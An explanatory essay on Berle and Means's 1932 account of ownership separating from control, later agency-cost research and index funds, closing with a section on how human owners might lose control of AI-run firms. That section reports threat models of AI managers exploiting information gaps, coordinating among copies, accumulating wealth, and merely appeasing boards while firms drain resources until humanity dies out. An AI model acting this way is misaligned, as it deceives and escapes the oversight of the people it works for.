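# Berle and Means on the separation of ownership and control, and what it implies for human owners of an AI-run economy

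## What Berle and Means argued in 1932

Ownership and control of a company are separate when the people who own its shares do not direct it and the people who direct it own little of it. Adam Smith had already worried about negligence in companies that managed other people's money, but the classic account is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist. The two worked together on a research project that began at Columbia University in 1928. They argued that the shareholders of the largest American companies still owned them but had lost the power to direct them.

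Cheffins and Bank, two law professors, write that the argument had a "profound and enduring influence". Later scholars have disputed the figures behind it, and economists took it as a starting point for agency theory, the study of what people lose when others act for them. Writers on AI now make a similar argument. If AI systems came to make most of the decisions inside firms, people might hold all the shares and still have little say in what the firms did. How good the comparison is depends on why shareholders lost control, which was largely because each held too few shares to sway a vote and many signed proxies that let management vote for them.

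### Shares, boards and votes

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It gives its holder a claim to dividends, which are the profits the company pays out, and usually a vote. The company itself, as a legal person, owns its factories; the shareholders do not. Nor do shareholders run the business. They elect a board of directors, normally once a year, and the board appoints the senior executives. Berle and Means called the directors and senior executives together "management".

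Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, used "control" in a narrower sense, to mean the actual power to choose the directors, or a majority of them. For instance, a child who inherits a business owns it, but a guardian controls it. Means allowed for exceptions, such as a bank that dictates policy to a company deeply in debt to it, but he thought that whoever could pick the board usually had control.

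Few shareholders attend the annual meeting where the vote takes place. Those who stay away can sign a proxy, a form that hands their votes to someone else, in practice a committee picked by the company's managers. A person with 100 of the Pennsylvania Railroad's roughly 11.5 million shares at the end of 1929 had less than a thousandth of one per cent of the votes. To unseat the board, this shareholder would have had to find and persuade tens of thousands of others at personal expense, and any gain from better management would have gone to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings. It was therefore sensible to sign the form or throw it away, and Berle and Means regarded such apathy as normal.

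### Five kinds of control

Means sorted companies by who could choose the board and on what basis. In the simplest case, one person or a small group owns practically all the stock. Henry Ford and his family, for example, owned all of the Ford Motor Company, so ownership and control had not separated there.

Majority control requires only a little more than half of the voting shares. A family with 51% of them can elect the board, and the holders of the other 49% lose most of their influence, so for them ownership is already nearly separate from control. Means named no company as an example. Such cases were scarce among the largest companies because half of a very large company costs a lot.

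Lawyers had found cheaper ways to control a company than owning most of its stock. In a pyramid, an investor buys just over half of one company, which owns just over half of a second, which owns just over half of a third. Each layer halves the stake required, so with n companies in the chain the investor needs only a little more than (1/2)ⁿ of the stock at the bottom. Issuing bonds and non-voting shares shrinks the stake further. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid to control eight major railroads, with combined assets of over two billion dollars, on an investment of less than twenty million. Their money made up 51 per cent of the capital of the company at the top, 8 per cent of the next one down, 4 per cent of the one below that, and less than 1 per cent of the investment in the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway.

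Means grouped pyramids with other legal devices that gave control of a company without majority ownership. When the car maker Dodge Brothers issued common stock in 1925, four-fifths of it carried no vote for directors, and the bank Dillon Read controlled the $130 million company with voting shares worth less than $2.25 million. The New York Stock Exchange afterwards refused to list new issues of non-voting common stock. Another device was the voting trust, in which trustees keep the votes and shareholders get certificates that pay dividends. The managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad set one up for a new company, Pennroad, and invited the railroad's shareholders to supply the capital.

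Minority control has no legal guarantee. It depends on a holder with a large block, though well short of half, attracting enough proxies from scattered shareholders to carry elections. John D. Rockefeller Jr. had dominated the Standard Oil Company of Indiana for years with 14.5 per cent of the votes. When he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers and wrote to the shareholders at considerable expense. Four days before the election in March 1929, both sides were reportedly still claiming a majority. Rockefeller won with 59 per cent of all the votes outstanding. Means doubted that a man with less money and prestige could have kept control with such a stake, and he treated the case as roughly the limit of minority control.

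Management control begins beyond that point, where no shareholder has a block large enough to dominate. The Pennsylvania Railroad was Means's best-documented example, because a congressional committee had traced its shares through brokers to their real owners. The largest holder, an employees' provident and loan association, had 0.34 per cent. The twenty largest together had 2.7 per cent, and none was a director or officer.

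### How managers came to choose their own boards

Ownership began to separate from control as companies grew. Berle and Means wrote that a typical nineteenth-century business was "limited in size by the personal wealth of the individuals in control". A national railroad or telephone network needed far more money than those individuals had, so companies sold shares to the public, and founders who could not buy their part of each new issue ended up with a smaller percentage of the company.

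Berle and Means's favourite example was AT&T, the telephone company. Lipartito and Morii's *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History* (2010) gives its number of shareholders as about 7,000 in 1900, 140,000 in 1920 and well over 400,000 by the time Berle and Means's book appeared. The average holding fell from 67 shares in 1911 to 35 in 1920. By Means's count, the largest shareholder had less than 1 per cent of the stock and the top twenty had 4.6 per cent, though he had not been able to identify the owners of shares held in brokers' names, as Congress had done for the Pennsylvania Railroad.

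When shares are spread this widely, even the biggest owner has little reason to organise the rest. If a better board had added a million dollars to the value of the Pennsylvania Railroad, its largest shareholder would have gained about 3,400 dollars. A campaign to reach the other owners could easily have cost more.

The sitting managers faced no such difficulty, because they appointed the proxy committee. Shareholders signed their votes over to the committee, which elected the board, and the board kept the managers. Means wrote that managers "can virtually dictate their own successors". The nearest parallel he could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next Pope. If a challenger appeared, the people in control could have the company pay for their side of the fight.

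One owner's experience at AT&T illustrates this. Between 1905 and 1907 the financier Clarence Mackay bought about 5 per cent of the company, four times as much as the next largest holder had, and claimed a seat on the board. According to Lipartito and Morii, the directors were already voting the 36 per cent of the stock held in the company's treasury under a trust agreement, and they also had proxies. AT&T's president told Mackay that it was "unwise to have any stock interest specifically represented on the Board". Mackay retorted that on this theory it would be better if directors owned no stock at all.

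Managers could still lose control. In 1929, a group of shareholders threw out the management of the Childs restaurant chain after it had allegedly tried to turn the customers into vegetarians. At the steelmaker Youngstown Sheet and Tube, managers who saw a new minority block of stock forming tried to escape by merging with a larger rival. Means therefore called management control only "comparatively secure" where stock was widely spread. But shareholders in these fights mostly chose between two groups of insiders or would-be insiders, and Means compared them to a populace supporting a palace revolution.

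### The two hundred largest companies

To find out how common this was, Means listed the 200 largest American companies outside banking and insurance at the end of 1929: 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial firms. Together they had gross assets of $81.2 billion, about 47.7 per cent of the total for all non-financial corporations. Two years earlier, the top 200 had held 44 per cent.

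He then classified each company by the size of its dominant block of stock. If a compact group held 80 per cent or more, he counted the company as privately owned, and if it held between 50 and 80 per cent, as majority-controlled. He drew the line between minority and management control at roughly 20 per cent, with exceptions for a few holders who plainly dominated with less. When the largest known block was between 5 and 20 per cent, Means usually recorded joint control and counted the company as half minority-controlled and half management-controlled.

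| Kind of control | Example | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost complete (private) ownership | Ford Motor Company | 6% | 4% |
| Majority ownership | none named | 5% | 2% |
| Legal device | Van Sweringen railroads | 21% | 22% |
| Minority control | Standard Oil of Indiana | 23% | 14% |
| Management control | Pennsylvania Railroad | 44% | 58% |
| In the hands of a receiver | none named | 1% | negligible |

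Bratton (2020) notes in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited* that Berle and Means repeat the two figures for management control in their book. Groups that owned half or more of the stock controlled only 11 per cent of the companies and 6 per cent of the wealth.

Means admitted that many of these percentages were only "careful guesses". He had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies. For others he used newspaper reports or relied on what Wall Street generally believed. Railroads were the best documented, thanks to Congress, and industrial firms the worst. The distinction matters because managers or holders of a legal device controlled 80 per cent of the railroads but only 54 per cent of the industrial companies.

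The percentages also describe what Means called ultimate control. If one company dominated another through a minority stake, and managers controlled the first, he counted both as management-controlled. This is defensible, but it raises the total for management control. Bratton points out that management control was the category left over when Means could find no dominant owner. Means had good evidence that many big companies had no large shareholder, and he inferred from this and from the way proxies worked that managers chose the boards. Lipartito and Morii call AT&T "quite exceptional" in how widely its shares had spread, and add that many American firms still had substantial family ownership.

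### What owners kept and what they gave up

Berle and Means thought the separation of ownership and control had changed what property was. They compared the shareholder to an independent craftsman who became a factory wage labourer, giving up the direction of his work in return for pay. They wrote that an investor in a modern corporation might likewise become "merely recipient of the wages of capital".

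Berle and Means described the change as a shift from active to passive property. A farm or a small shop is active property, because its owner can possess, manage and alter it. A share is passive property, a set of expectations about income from things that other people manage. The owner of a horse has to feed it, and bury it if it dies. A shareholder has no such duties, but also can't manage or alter what the company owns. Shareholders who dislike the way a company is going can do little except sell at the market price. Being able to sell quickly was a real gain, and part of what investors received in exchange for giving up control.

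Whether owners suffer from the exchange depends on what the people in control want. In the chapter *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, Berle and Means first supposed that they want money. If someone who controls a company with 60 per cent of its stock sells it a property at an unfair profit of a million dollars, the controller loses 600,000 dollars as a shareholder but still comes out 400,000 ahead. With 1 per cent of the stock, the controller would come out 990,000 dollars ahead. In general, a controller who holds a fraction s of the shares and takes an amount G out of the company nets (1 − s)G. The smaller the stake of those in control, the more they gain at the owners' expense, and in a management-controlled company that stake is close to nothing.

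Berle and Means had in mind several railroads that went into receivership or financial trouble between 1900 and 1915 after dealings that seemed designed to benefit whoever controlled them. By 1932 the law made outright looting difficult, so they expected insiders to use subtler methods, such as steering profitable business to a second company they owned or trading on inside information.

Managers might also have motives other than greed. They might reinvest profits to enlarge their own power, or out of professional pride pay workers more and build better products than shareholders' returns would justify. Berle and Means counted these as conflicts with the owners too, even where workers or customers gained. If managers wanted the prestige of success, and people measured success by profit, their interests could match the owners'. Berle and Means declined to speculate about which motive was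 most common. They concluded that the people in control were about as likely to have interests opposed to the owners' as to share them, and that shareholders had become the suppliers of means for "new princes". They based this argument on managers' incentives and opportunities, not on measurements of how much managers actually took.

Shareholders relied mainly on the law to protect them from the people who controlled the corporation. Courts required directors to attend to the business, to be loyal to the corporation and to show reasonable prudence. But most courts held that directors owed this loyalty to the corporation, not to individual shareholders. A director who learned that the company had struck oil could therefore buy shares from an owner who had not heard the news and keep the profit, since the company had lost nothing. Berle and Means warned that without duties shareholders could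 enforce, a share would be only "a piece of paper representing a capital contribution", worth whatever the people in charge chose to make it worth.

### Whom managers should serve

Berle's remedy, set out in 1931, was to treat managers as trustees who hold all their powers for the shareholders' benefit. Merrick Dodd of Harvard Law School objected in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* (1932). He agreed that the law should stop managers from diverting profits into their own pockets, but he did not accept that companies exist only to make profits for shareholders.

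Dodd thought business was private property only in a qualified sense. Legislators already required railroads to serve all customers alike at reasonable rates, even where favouring some would have been more profitable, and he expected public opinion to demand more such rules, especially for workers. But he saw that managers could obey every rule and still work solely for shareholders. He therefore also argued that the corporation was a real institution, distinct from its shareholders, and that managers were trustees for the institution. On this view, they could spend the corporation's money as a responsible member of the community would.

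Dodd's model was Owen Young, an executive of General Electric, who had described three groups with an interest in the company: fifty-odd thousand shareholders, nearly a hundred thousand workers, and the customers and general public. Dodd based part of his case on the separation of ownership and control. He argued that absentee owners who had never seen the property were unlikely to develop a sense of public duty, so if anyone in a large company did, it would have to be the managers. He acknowledged that managers might be too close to capital, that less scrupulous competitors might undercut them, and that asking them to balance conflicting interests might give them "dangerous powers". He claimed only that the law did not forbid them to try.

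Berle replied within the year and conceded that Dodd's position was sound as economics and social theory. His objection was practical, since the men who ran industry did not think of themselves as public servants and nothing in sight would make them act as such. If lawyers loosened managers' duty to shareholders before establishing a clear and enforceable duty to someone else, managers would answer to nobody. By his estimate, between five and eight million Americans held stock, and many more depended on it through savings banks and life insurance. He thought it safer to keep the shareholders' weak but enforceable claim than to replace it with a more generous one that courts would not enforce.

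The book's last chapter is closer to Dodd's position than this exchange suggests. In it, Berle and Means argued that shareholders, having given up control and responsibility, had also given up the right to have companies run solely in their interest, and that this right did not pass to managers. "Rigid enforcement of property rights" would have to give way once there was a "convincing system of community obligations". Bratton quotes their programme: fair wages, security for employees, reasonable service to the public and stable business. The people in control would become a "purely neutral technocracy" (a phrase The New York Review of Books singled out in 1963), "balancing a variety of claims by various groups in the community".

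The book looks inconsistent because it asks for stricter duties to shareholders in the middle and demotes shareholders at the end. Bratton's explanation is that Berle wrote the parts over several years, starting in the boom as a supporter of shareholders and finishing in the Depression as an adviser to Franklin Roosevelt. The two positions can also be consistent if shareholders keep their claim until the wider obligations exist and someone can enforce them.

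Means said in 1982 that readers had focused on the wrong problem. He had always thought the concentration of so much production in 200 companies was a much larger problem than the separation of ownership from control. Lipartito and Morii likewise read the book as mainly about power and who is accountable for it. The economists who drew on the book in later decades were more interested in whether managers cost shareholders money.

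## What later critics found, and how shareholders regained ground

Berle and Means classed about 88 companies as management-controlled. Cheffins (2018), in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle-Means Corporation*, counts only 21 for which they had direct evidence that nobody held 20 per cent of the votes. They inferred management control at the others. Critics therefore disputed how common management control was, as well as how much harm it did.

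### How common management control was

In the late 1930s, a federal committee on the concentration of economic power asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to find out who owned the 200 largest non-financial companies. SEC staff obtained lists of the 20 largest shareholders in each company, mostly as of the end of 1937. *The Distribution of Ownership in the 200 Largest Non-Financial Corporations* (1940) concluded that families controlled about 40 per cent of the companies and other corporations controlled another 30 per cent. It found no dominant group in the remaining 30 per cent. The du Ponts, Mellons and Rockefellers controlled 15 of the companies, with combined assets of over $8 billion.

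The SEC staff defined control loosely, so a family with a fairly small block could qualify if it had people in management and the other shares were widely scattered. The economist Robert Gordon went through the same figures in 1945 and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Cheffins and Bank (2009) recount in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* that he first removed 24 companies that were really parts of other companies. The staff had found a dominant group in 118 of the remaining 176, but in 60 of those the group held less than 30 per cent, and in 33 of the 60 two or more families or corporations shared the stake. Gordon thought that small, compact groups probably controlled fewer than a third of the 176 through their own shares. Much of the disagreement was about whether several families with a quarter of the stock between them would act as one owner, which a list of shareholders can't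 show.

The lists also exaggerated concentration, because a bank or broker holding shares for many clients appeared as one large owner. In ten widely held companies, holdings of more than 5,000 shares made up 36.1 per cent of the common stock. When the SEC staff left out banks and brokers, the figure fell to 23.5 per cent.

AT&T was a poor guide to other companies. Lipartito and Morii found only one other American firm with 400,000 shareholders, and only ten with more than 100,000. Among the 75 largest industrial firms, the median was 21,000 shareholders. AT&T's managers had also spread its shares among many owners partly on purpose. Theodore Vail, who became president in 1907, paid a steady 8 per cent dividend and sold stock to small investors, and 78 per cent of shareholders owned 25 shares or fewer by 1921. After that, nobody could easily buy a block big enough to threaten the board, as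 Clarence Mackay had done.

Later researchers continued to classify large companies and to disagree. Cheffins and Bank collected their results, including those of Larner, Chevalier, Herman, and the team of Gadhoum, Lang and Young.

| Study | Companies | Smallest stake that usually counted as control | Share with no controlling owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 200 largest non-financial, about 1937 | none fixed | 30% |
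| Larner | 200 largest non-financial, 1963 | 10% | 85% |
| Chevalier | 200 largest manufacturers, 1965 | 5% | 40% |
| Herman | 200 largest non-financial, 1974 | 5% | 83% |
| Gadhoum, Lang and Young | 500 largest listed, mid-1990s | 10% | 61% |

Cheffins and Bank attribute much of the disagreement to the threshold, since a researcher who counts a 5 per cent holder as a controller will find more controllers. But the threshold can't explain all of it, because Herman used 5 per cent and still put 83 per cent of companies under management control. Some of the gap between Herman and Chevalier probably comes from the railroads and utilities in Herman's list, and some from differing judgements about who had influence.

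Company size matters too. In a random sample of 375 listed companies in 1995, Holderness found that 96 per cent had a shareholder with at least 5 per cent, and called diffuse ownership a myth. Most listed companies, though, are much smaller than the ones Berle and Means wrote about. In 2004, 79 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of very large American firms, had no block above 10 per cent held by insiders, governments or other companies. Cheffins and Bank conclude that ownership and control never separated completely, but that the typical very large company has no dominant shareholder. Management control became more common after the Second World War, so Berle and Means's account fits the 1960s better than 1929.

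### Whether it cost shareholders money

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, thought it a serious gap that Berle and Means had not measured how much managers took. If managers without a dominant shareholder did as they liked, they should have paid themselves more, and their companies should have earned less. *The Literature of Economics* (Stigler and Friedland, 1983) tested both predictions with data on large companies of the 1930s and found no reliable difference in pay or profits.

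This counts against the view that management control was very costly, but the test was weak because companies with a dominant shareholder also had abuses. Lipartito and Morii argue that Berle and Means worried more about large shareholders robbing small ones than about hired managers. In one of the book's examples, the New York Central Railroad took over a smaller line, the New York and Northern, and diverted its traffic. When the minority shareholders complained, the New York Central let the smaller line default on its bonds, which wiped out their stock. If controlling owners took as much as managers did, the two groups of companies would show similar profits even though small shareholders lost in both.

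Comparisons of profit also have a selection problem. Demsetz and Lehn (1985) found no relation between concentrated ownership and profit among 511 American companies, and argued that none should be expected, because owners keep large blocks of shares where watching managers is worthwhile and sell down where it isn't. If they are right, separation is common where it does little harm, and we can learn little from comparing profits about what would happen if an owner gave up control of a company that needed watching.

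Sorting companies into two classes may also hide an effect. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) studied the ratio of market value to the cost of replacing assets at 371 of the largest industrial companies. The ratio rose as the board's combined stake went from nothing to 5 per cent, fell between 5 and 25 per cent, and then rose slowly. They suggested that a moderate stake can make managers hard to remove without making them care enough about the share price. Selection could also affect this result.

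### Agency costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined the loss as agency costs, which arise when a principal engages an agent to do something and leaves the agent some freedom to decide how. These costs have three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent, for example on audits. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour, such as accepting a contract that rules out certain decisions. Residual loss is the value the principal still loses because the agent's choices are not the best ones for the principal.

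Suppose a founder owns all of a company and wants a grander office, which would cost the company $100 and be worth $60 to the founder. The founder would lose $40 overall, so decides against it. After selling half the shares, the founder would bear only $50 of the cost and still get the $60 benefit, so goes ahead. In general, a manager who owns a fraction s of the shares will take a perk that costs the company C and is worth B to the manager whenever B is greater than sC. In this example, that happens once the founder's stake falls below 60 per cent.

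Who loses depends on what the buyers expected. If they paid $500 for their half and the office then reduced the company's value to $900, they lose $50 and the founder gains $10. But buyers who expect the office will pay only $450, leaving the founder with $450 in cash, shares worth $450 and an office worth $60 to him or her, or $960 in all. With a believable promise not to build the office, the founder would have had $1,000. The founder therefore bears the whole $40 residual loss and would gladly pay to make the promise believable. If a $15 audit did that, agency costs would fall from $40 to $15.

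Jensen and Meckling thus had reason to expect private remedies for problems that Berle and Means had left mostly to the law. But the argument works best for a founder selling shares to buyers who know what to expect. A manager hired forty years later never sold anyone the shares, so whoever holds them at the time bears the loss from any unexpected extravagance.

Giving managers shares also deters perks better than it deters theft. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, point out that a manager who spends a dollar of the company's money on perks may get only a few cents' worth of enjoyment from it, so even a modest shareholding is a deterrent. A manager who steals a dollar gets the whole dollar, so theft pays at any stake below 100 per cent, as Berle and Means had shown. Ma and Shleifer think this is why Berle and Means, who were concerned with self-dealing, relied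 on the law, while Jensen and Meckling, who modelled perks, could rely on incentives.

Fama and Jensen (1983) asked how organisations survive when the people who make decisions don't bear most of the financial consequences. They divided decisions into four steps: proposing, approving, carrying out, and checking the results. They hypothesised that successful organisations give proposing and carrying out to one set of people, and approving and checking to another. In a large company, executives propose and carry out decisions, while the board of directors approves them and checks the results. The board can also dismiss executives and set their pay. Fama and Jensen saw the same division in nonprofits, which have no shareholders.

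How much protection this gives depends on who picks the board. When managers choose the directors through the proxy machinery, as Means described, the directors who approve a decision owe their seats to the managers who proposed it. Jensen later lost confidence in boards, and by 1993 he was writing about "the failure of internal control systems".

### Takeovers, debt and pay in stock

The law professor Henry Manne had described a way around the board in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965). If managers run a company badly, its share price falls. An outsider can then buy a majority of the shares, replace the managers and profit when the price recovers. This avoids the difficulty that had discouraged the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders, because someone who buys half the company gets half of the gain from improving it. Managers who want to keep their jobs have a reason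 to keep the share price up even if no bidder appears.

For a time this was a real threat. Ma and Shleifer report that 143 of the Fortune 500, or 28 per cent, lost their independence in the takeover boom of the 1980s. Jensen and Ruback (1983), reviewing earlier research, put the average gain to shareholders of target companies at about 30 per cent in successful tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from shareholders. Bidders' shareholders gained about 4 per cent. Selling shareholders did well, but these figures don't show that the companies were better run afterwards, since some of the gain could have come from lower taxes or at workers' expense.

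Managers fought back against hostile takeovers. Many boards adopted the poison pill, which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares cheaply once the bidder's stake passes a set limit. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed it in 1985, and many states passed laws that made hostile bids harder. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) studied how managers behaved after those laws reduced the threat of a takeover. Wages rose, companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. This is some of the better evidence that takeovers had disciplined managers, though it suggests that many managers cared more about a quiet life than about building a bigger company.

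In 1986 Jensen recommended debt as a way to keep managers from wasting free cash flow, the money left over after a company has funded every project worth doing. Managers can hand this money to shareholders or spend it on expanding their own empires. They can easily break a promise to pay higher dividends, but if they miss interest payments on a loan, lenders can force the company into bankruptcy. In a leveraged buyout, investors borrow most of the price of a company, buy all its shares and give the managers a substantial stake. The company then has heavy debts and only a few owners, who watch it closely.

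Kaplan (1989) found that operating income and cash flow rose in the three years after a set of large buyouts in the early and middle 1980s. But Kaplan and Stein (1993) counted at least 22 defaults among 83 large buyouts from the second half of the decade, compared with one among 41 from 1980 to 1984. Jensen and Meckling had anticipated part of the problem. When a company owes a lot, its owners keep the gains from a risky bet while the lenders bear much of the loss.

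Companies pay managers in stock to make them owners too. Jensen and Murphy (1990) estimated that a typical chief executive's wealth changed by only $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. In the following decade, companies gave out far more stock and options (rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now). Even so, managers of the biggest companies could never own much of them. Cheffins and Bank cite figures showing that, at the 420 largest listed companies in 1995, officers and directors together held an average of 1.5 per cent of the shares.

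Whether 1.5 per cent is too little depends on the decision. A chief executive with that stake bears only $1.50 of the cost of a $100 perk, which does little to deter the spending. But 1.5 per cent of a $10 billion company is $150 million, and a strategy that raised the company's value by a tenth would earn the executive $15 million. The economist Paul Sweezy had similarly argued in 1942 that what counted was how much of a manager's own fortune was in the company. Stock pay should therefore improve large strategic choices more than it curbs small extravagances.

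Stock pay also gives managers a reason to tamper with the share price or the pay itself. Lipartito and Morii cite Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001, as a case of managers manipulating the numbers that were supposed to be used to discipline them. Heron and Lie (2009) estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated about one in seven option grants to top executives between 1996 and 2005, typically so that the executives could buy shares at a lower price. Stock pay works only if someone other than the managers controls how it is set and measured, but a management-controlled company lacks such outside control, which was the original problem.

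### Profits and what shareholders want

Shareholder value, the doctrine that a company should be run to maximise its shareholders' financial return, gave these devices a common purpose. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that an executive who spends company money on social causes is spending other people's money, and that shareholders can give to causes themselves. In *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), Hansmann and Kraakman wrote that the debate over whom companies should serve was largely over. They argued that contracts and regulation could protect workers, creditors and customers, and that managers told to serve everyone would be hard to hold to account, a point close to Berle's reply to Dodd. They expected other countries to adopt the same view, partly because rival systems had performed worse.

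In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Hart and Zingales accepted that managers should serve shareholders but denied that shareholders want only money. Suppose a company can earn an extra $100 by polluting a river, and cleaning the river would cost $300. Maximising market value means polluting. Shareholders who care about the river might prefer to give up the $100, since it would not cover the cleanup. Friedman's division of labour, in which companies make money and shareholders do good with it, works when shareholders can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it, but often they can't.

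Hart and Zingales proposed letting shareholders vote on such policies. They also warned that takeovers can push a company towards profits that most of its owners would have voted against. A bidder who plans to pollute can offer a slightly higher price, and each small shareholder may accept, knowing that one refusal won't prevent the pollution. A vote would avoid this, provided that the people who cast it knew what the owners wanted, and by 2017 most of those votes belonged to institutions.

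### Index funds and other institutions

American mutual funds, pension funds and insurers held 18 per cent of corporate equity in 1970 and 47 per cent in 2008, according to Cheffins and Bank. Much of the later growth was in index funds, which buy every share in a list such as the S&P 500 and charge very low fees. The Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade body, reported in 2025 that index funds held about half of the money in American long-term funds. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street dominate the business. BlackRock alone managed about $13.5 trillion of assets of all kinds in September 2025. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) calculated that the three firms together held an average of about 20 per cent of each S&P 500 company but cast about 25 per cent of the votes, because many other shareholders don't vote.

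By Means's standard, a single holder with 20 per cent of the votes could control a company. Gilson and Gordon therefore argued in 2013 that the premise of dispersed ownership was now wrong. Cheffins replies that institutions are passive by habit and that index funds have particular reasons to be passive. Suppose an index manager's funds hold 8 per cent of a company and charge 0.05 per cent a year. If the manager persuades the company to make a change that adds $1 billion to its value, the funds' investors gain $80 million, and the manager collects an extra $40,000 a year in fees. Rival funds tracking the same index gain just as much without doing anything.

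In 1968, a congressional subcommittee reported that at least one of 49 large banks held 5 per cent or more of the stock in nearly a third of 650 big companies, through the trust funds they managed for clients. Berle himself said that fifteen or twenty banks could now mobilise voting control of much of American industry, but they never did. Cheffins and Bank explain that a bank using clients' shares to win business for itself risked lawsuits, and one that concentrated its holdings to gain control risked lower returns than its competitors. Banks that disliked a company's managers usually sold the shares. An index fund doesn't have that option while the company stays in the index.

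Institutions do matter when someone else starts a contest for board seats. In 2021, Engine No. 1, a small investment firm that owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil, ran its own candidates for the board and won three seats with votes from the large index managers. Mackay had not been able to get one seat at AT&T with 5 per cent. A challenger once had to reach hundreds of thousands of shareholders, but can now get many of the votes it needs by persuading a few dozen professionals.

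That makes managers easier to remove, but it doesn't put the owners back in charge. Savers bear the funds' gains and losses, but the fund manager usually votes the shares, so two agents now stand between the saver and the company. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have begun to let some investors choose among voting policies, but most savers have as little reason to study the choices as the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders had to read their proxy forms.

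## How human owners could lose control of AI-run firms

Many people who expect AI to take over most work think that owning capital will protect them. About 60 per cent of American GDP now pays for labour, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). If AI systems did that work, most of the money would go to the owners of the systems and of the firms that used them. Shareholders could stop working and live on dividends. As owners, they would also decide what the firms did.

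Berle and Means rejected that last step for large companies in 1932, and several writers on AI reject it for AI-run firms, arguing that people could keep their shares and still lose control of the firms. Some add that people would also lose their shares, a separate claim that needs different assumptions.

### Why AI managers might be harder to control

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that owning capital would not keep people in charge, even if they owned everything at first and the transition were peaceful. Investors already have little control over the companies they own, usually only enough to prevent the worst abuses. Millidge gave three causes for this and expected AI to make all of them worse.

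Managers know more than investors because they work in the business every day, while investors see mainly what managers report. An AI manager could take in more information than any human overseer, work faster and perhaps reason better, so the gap would grow. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal paper, lists this information asymmetry as one of four old principal-agent problems that return with AI. The others are the limits of an agent's authority, its loyalty, and its power to delegate work to other agents.

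Investors are also scattered, as they were at the Pennsylvania Railroad, while managers focus on one company. Millidge expected AI managers to be more united than human ones and better at coordinating with AIs elsewhere. Their unity could matter a good deal, because when Means saw managers lose control, it was often to other insiders. If copies of one AI system filled every senior post, shareholders might never have a dispute among managers to exploit.

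The last cause is that outsiders struggle to understand a business, because much of how it works depends on relationships and habits that don't appear in its accounts. Millidge thought AI-run companies would grow fastest in new industries that human investors barely understood. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. Millidge concluded that people could lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership.

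It is disputed whether a cleverer agent must cause its principal much larger losses. The economist Robin Hanson has said that models in which a principal of limited rationality hires a perfectly rational agent don't show hugely greater losses. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, a forum post on the dispute, calls these losses "agency rents". One reply is that the standard models assume the principal understands the deal well enough never to end up worse off than if they hadn't delegated. That assumption may not hold for owners who can't follow what their company does.

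### Whether people would keep their shares

Millidge also claims that people's share of ownership would shrink. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital in Europe and dominated its politics. Within one or two centuries, they had lost that position to people who owned factories and railways. The new firms often began with little money and grew out of their own profits, so the aristocrats had few chances to invest in them. Millidge thinks index funds would not solve this, because they hold today's big companies and miss most start-ups.

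Suppose that people lose 1 per cent of their share of capital to AIs in every round of investment. After n rounds, they hold 0.99ⁿ of the total. Their share falls below half after 69 rounds and is about 37 per cent after 100. Millidge thought the real loss would be far larger, since established owners today probably capture less than half of the value that growth creates.

The result depends heavily on what leaks. The 37 per cent figure assumes that the leak applies to all capital in each round. If the same leak applies only to new wealth, and the economy doubles every round, people still have about 61 per cent after 100 doublings, which is more growth than anyone needs to plan for. If 50 per cent of new wealth leaks, they have less than 6 per cent after ten doublings, but they are nearly 60 times as rich as at the start because the economy is 1,024 times as large. Millidge expected most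 people to live better while their share of power fell.

The share of wealth that the aristocrats lost went to other people, so humanity as a whole still owned everything. Humanity's share can shrink only if AIs can keep money, and the law doesn't now let software own property. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes companies that people own and AIs run, notes that the AI "employees" would have no legal identity for holding money. The law could change. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AIs self-ownership and the right to make contracts. Argentina's president has proposed a new legal category for companies operated by AI agents, according to *A Company That Was Nobody*, an online essay in favour of the idea, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari has objected to it.

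Dilution is a danger when AIs can hold wealth and use it for their own ends. If AIs were fully aligned with their owners, money in their hands would still serve people. One reader of the reposted essay replied that this would be as if most industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching the aristocracy.

### Boards that stop checking

Owners might also give up control knowingly, because of competition. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario that begins with software for assisting managers. The software improves until it can replace most managers, sometimes even chief executives, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. In time, firms in materials, construction, utilities and robotics form a "production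 web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

The web of companies sells people cheap and plentiful goods, which makes it hard to persuade a court that anyone has been harmed. It trades in digital currencies that are hard to audit. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web too much to stop it. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

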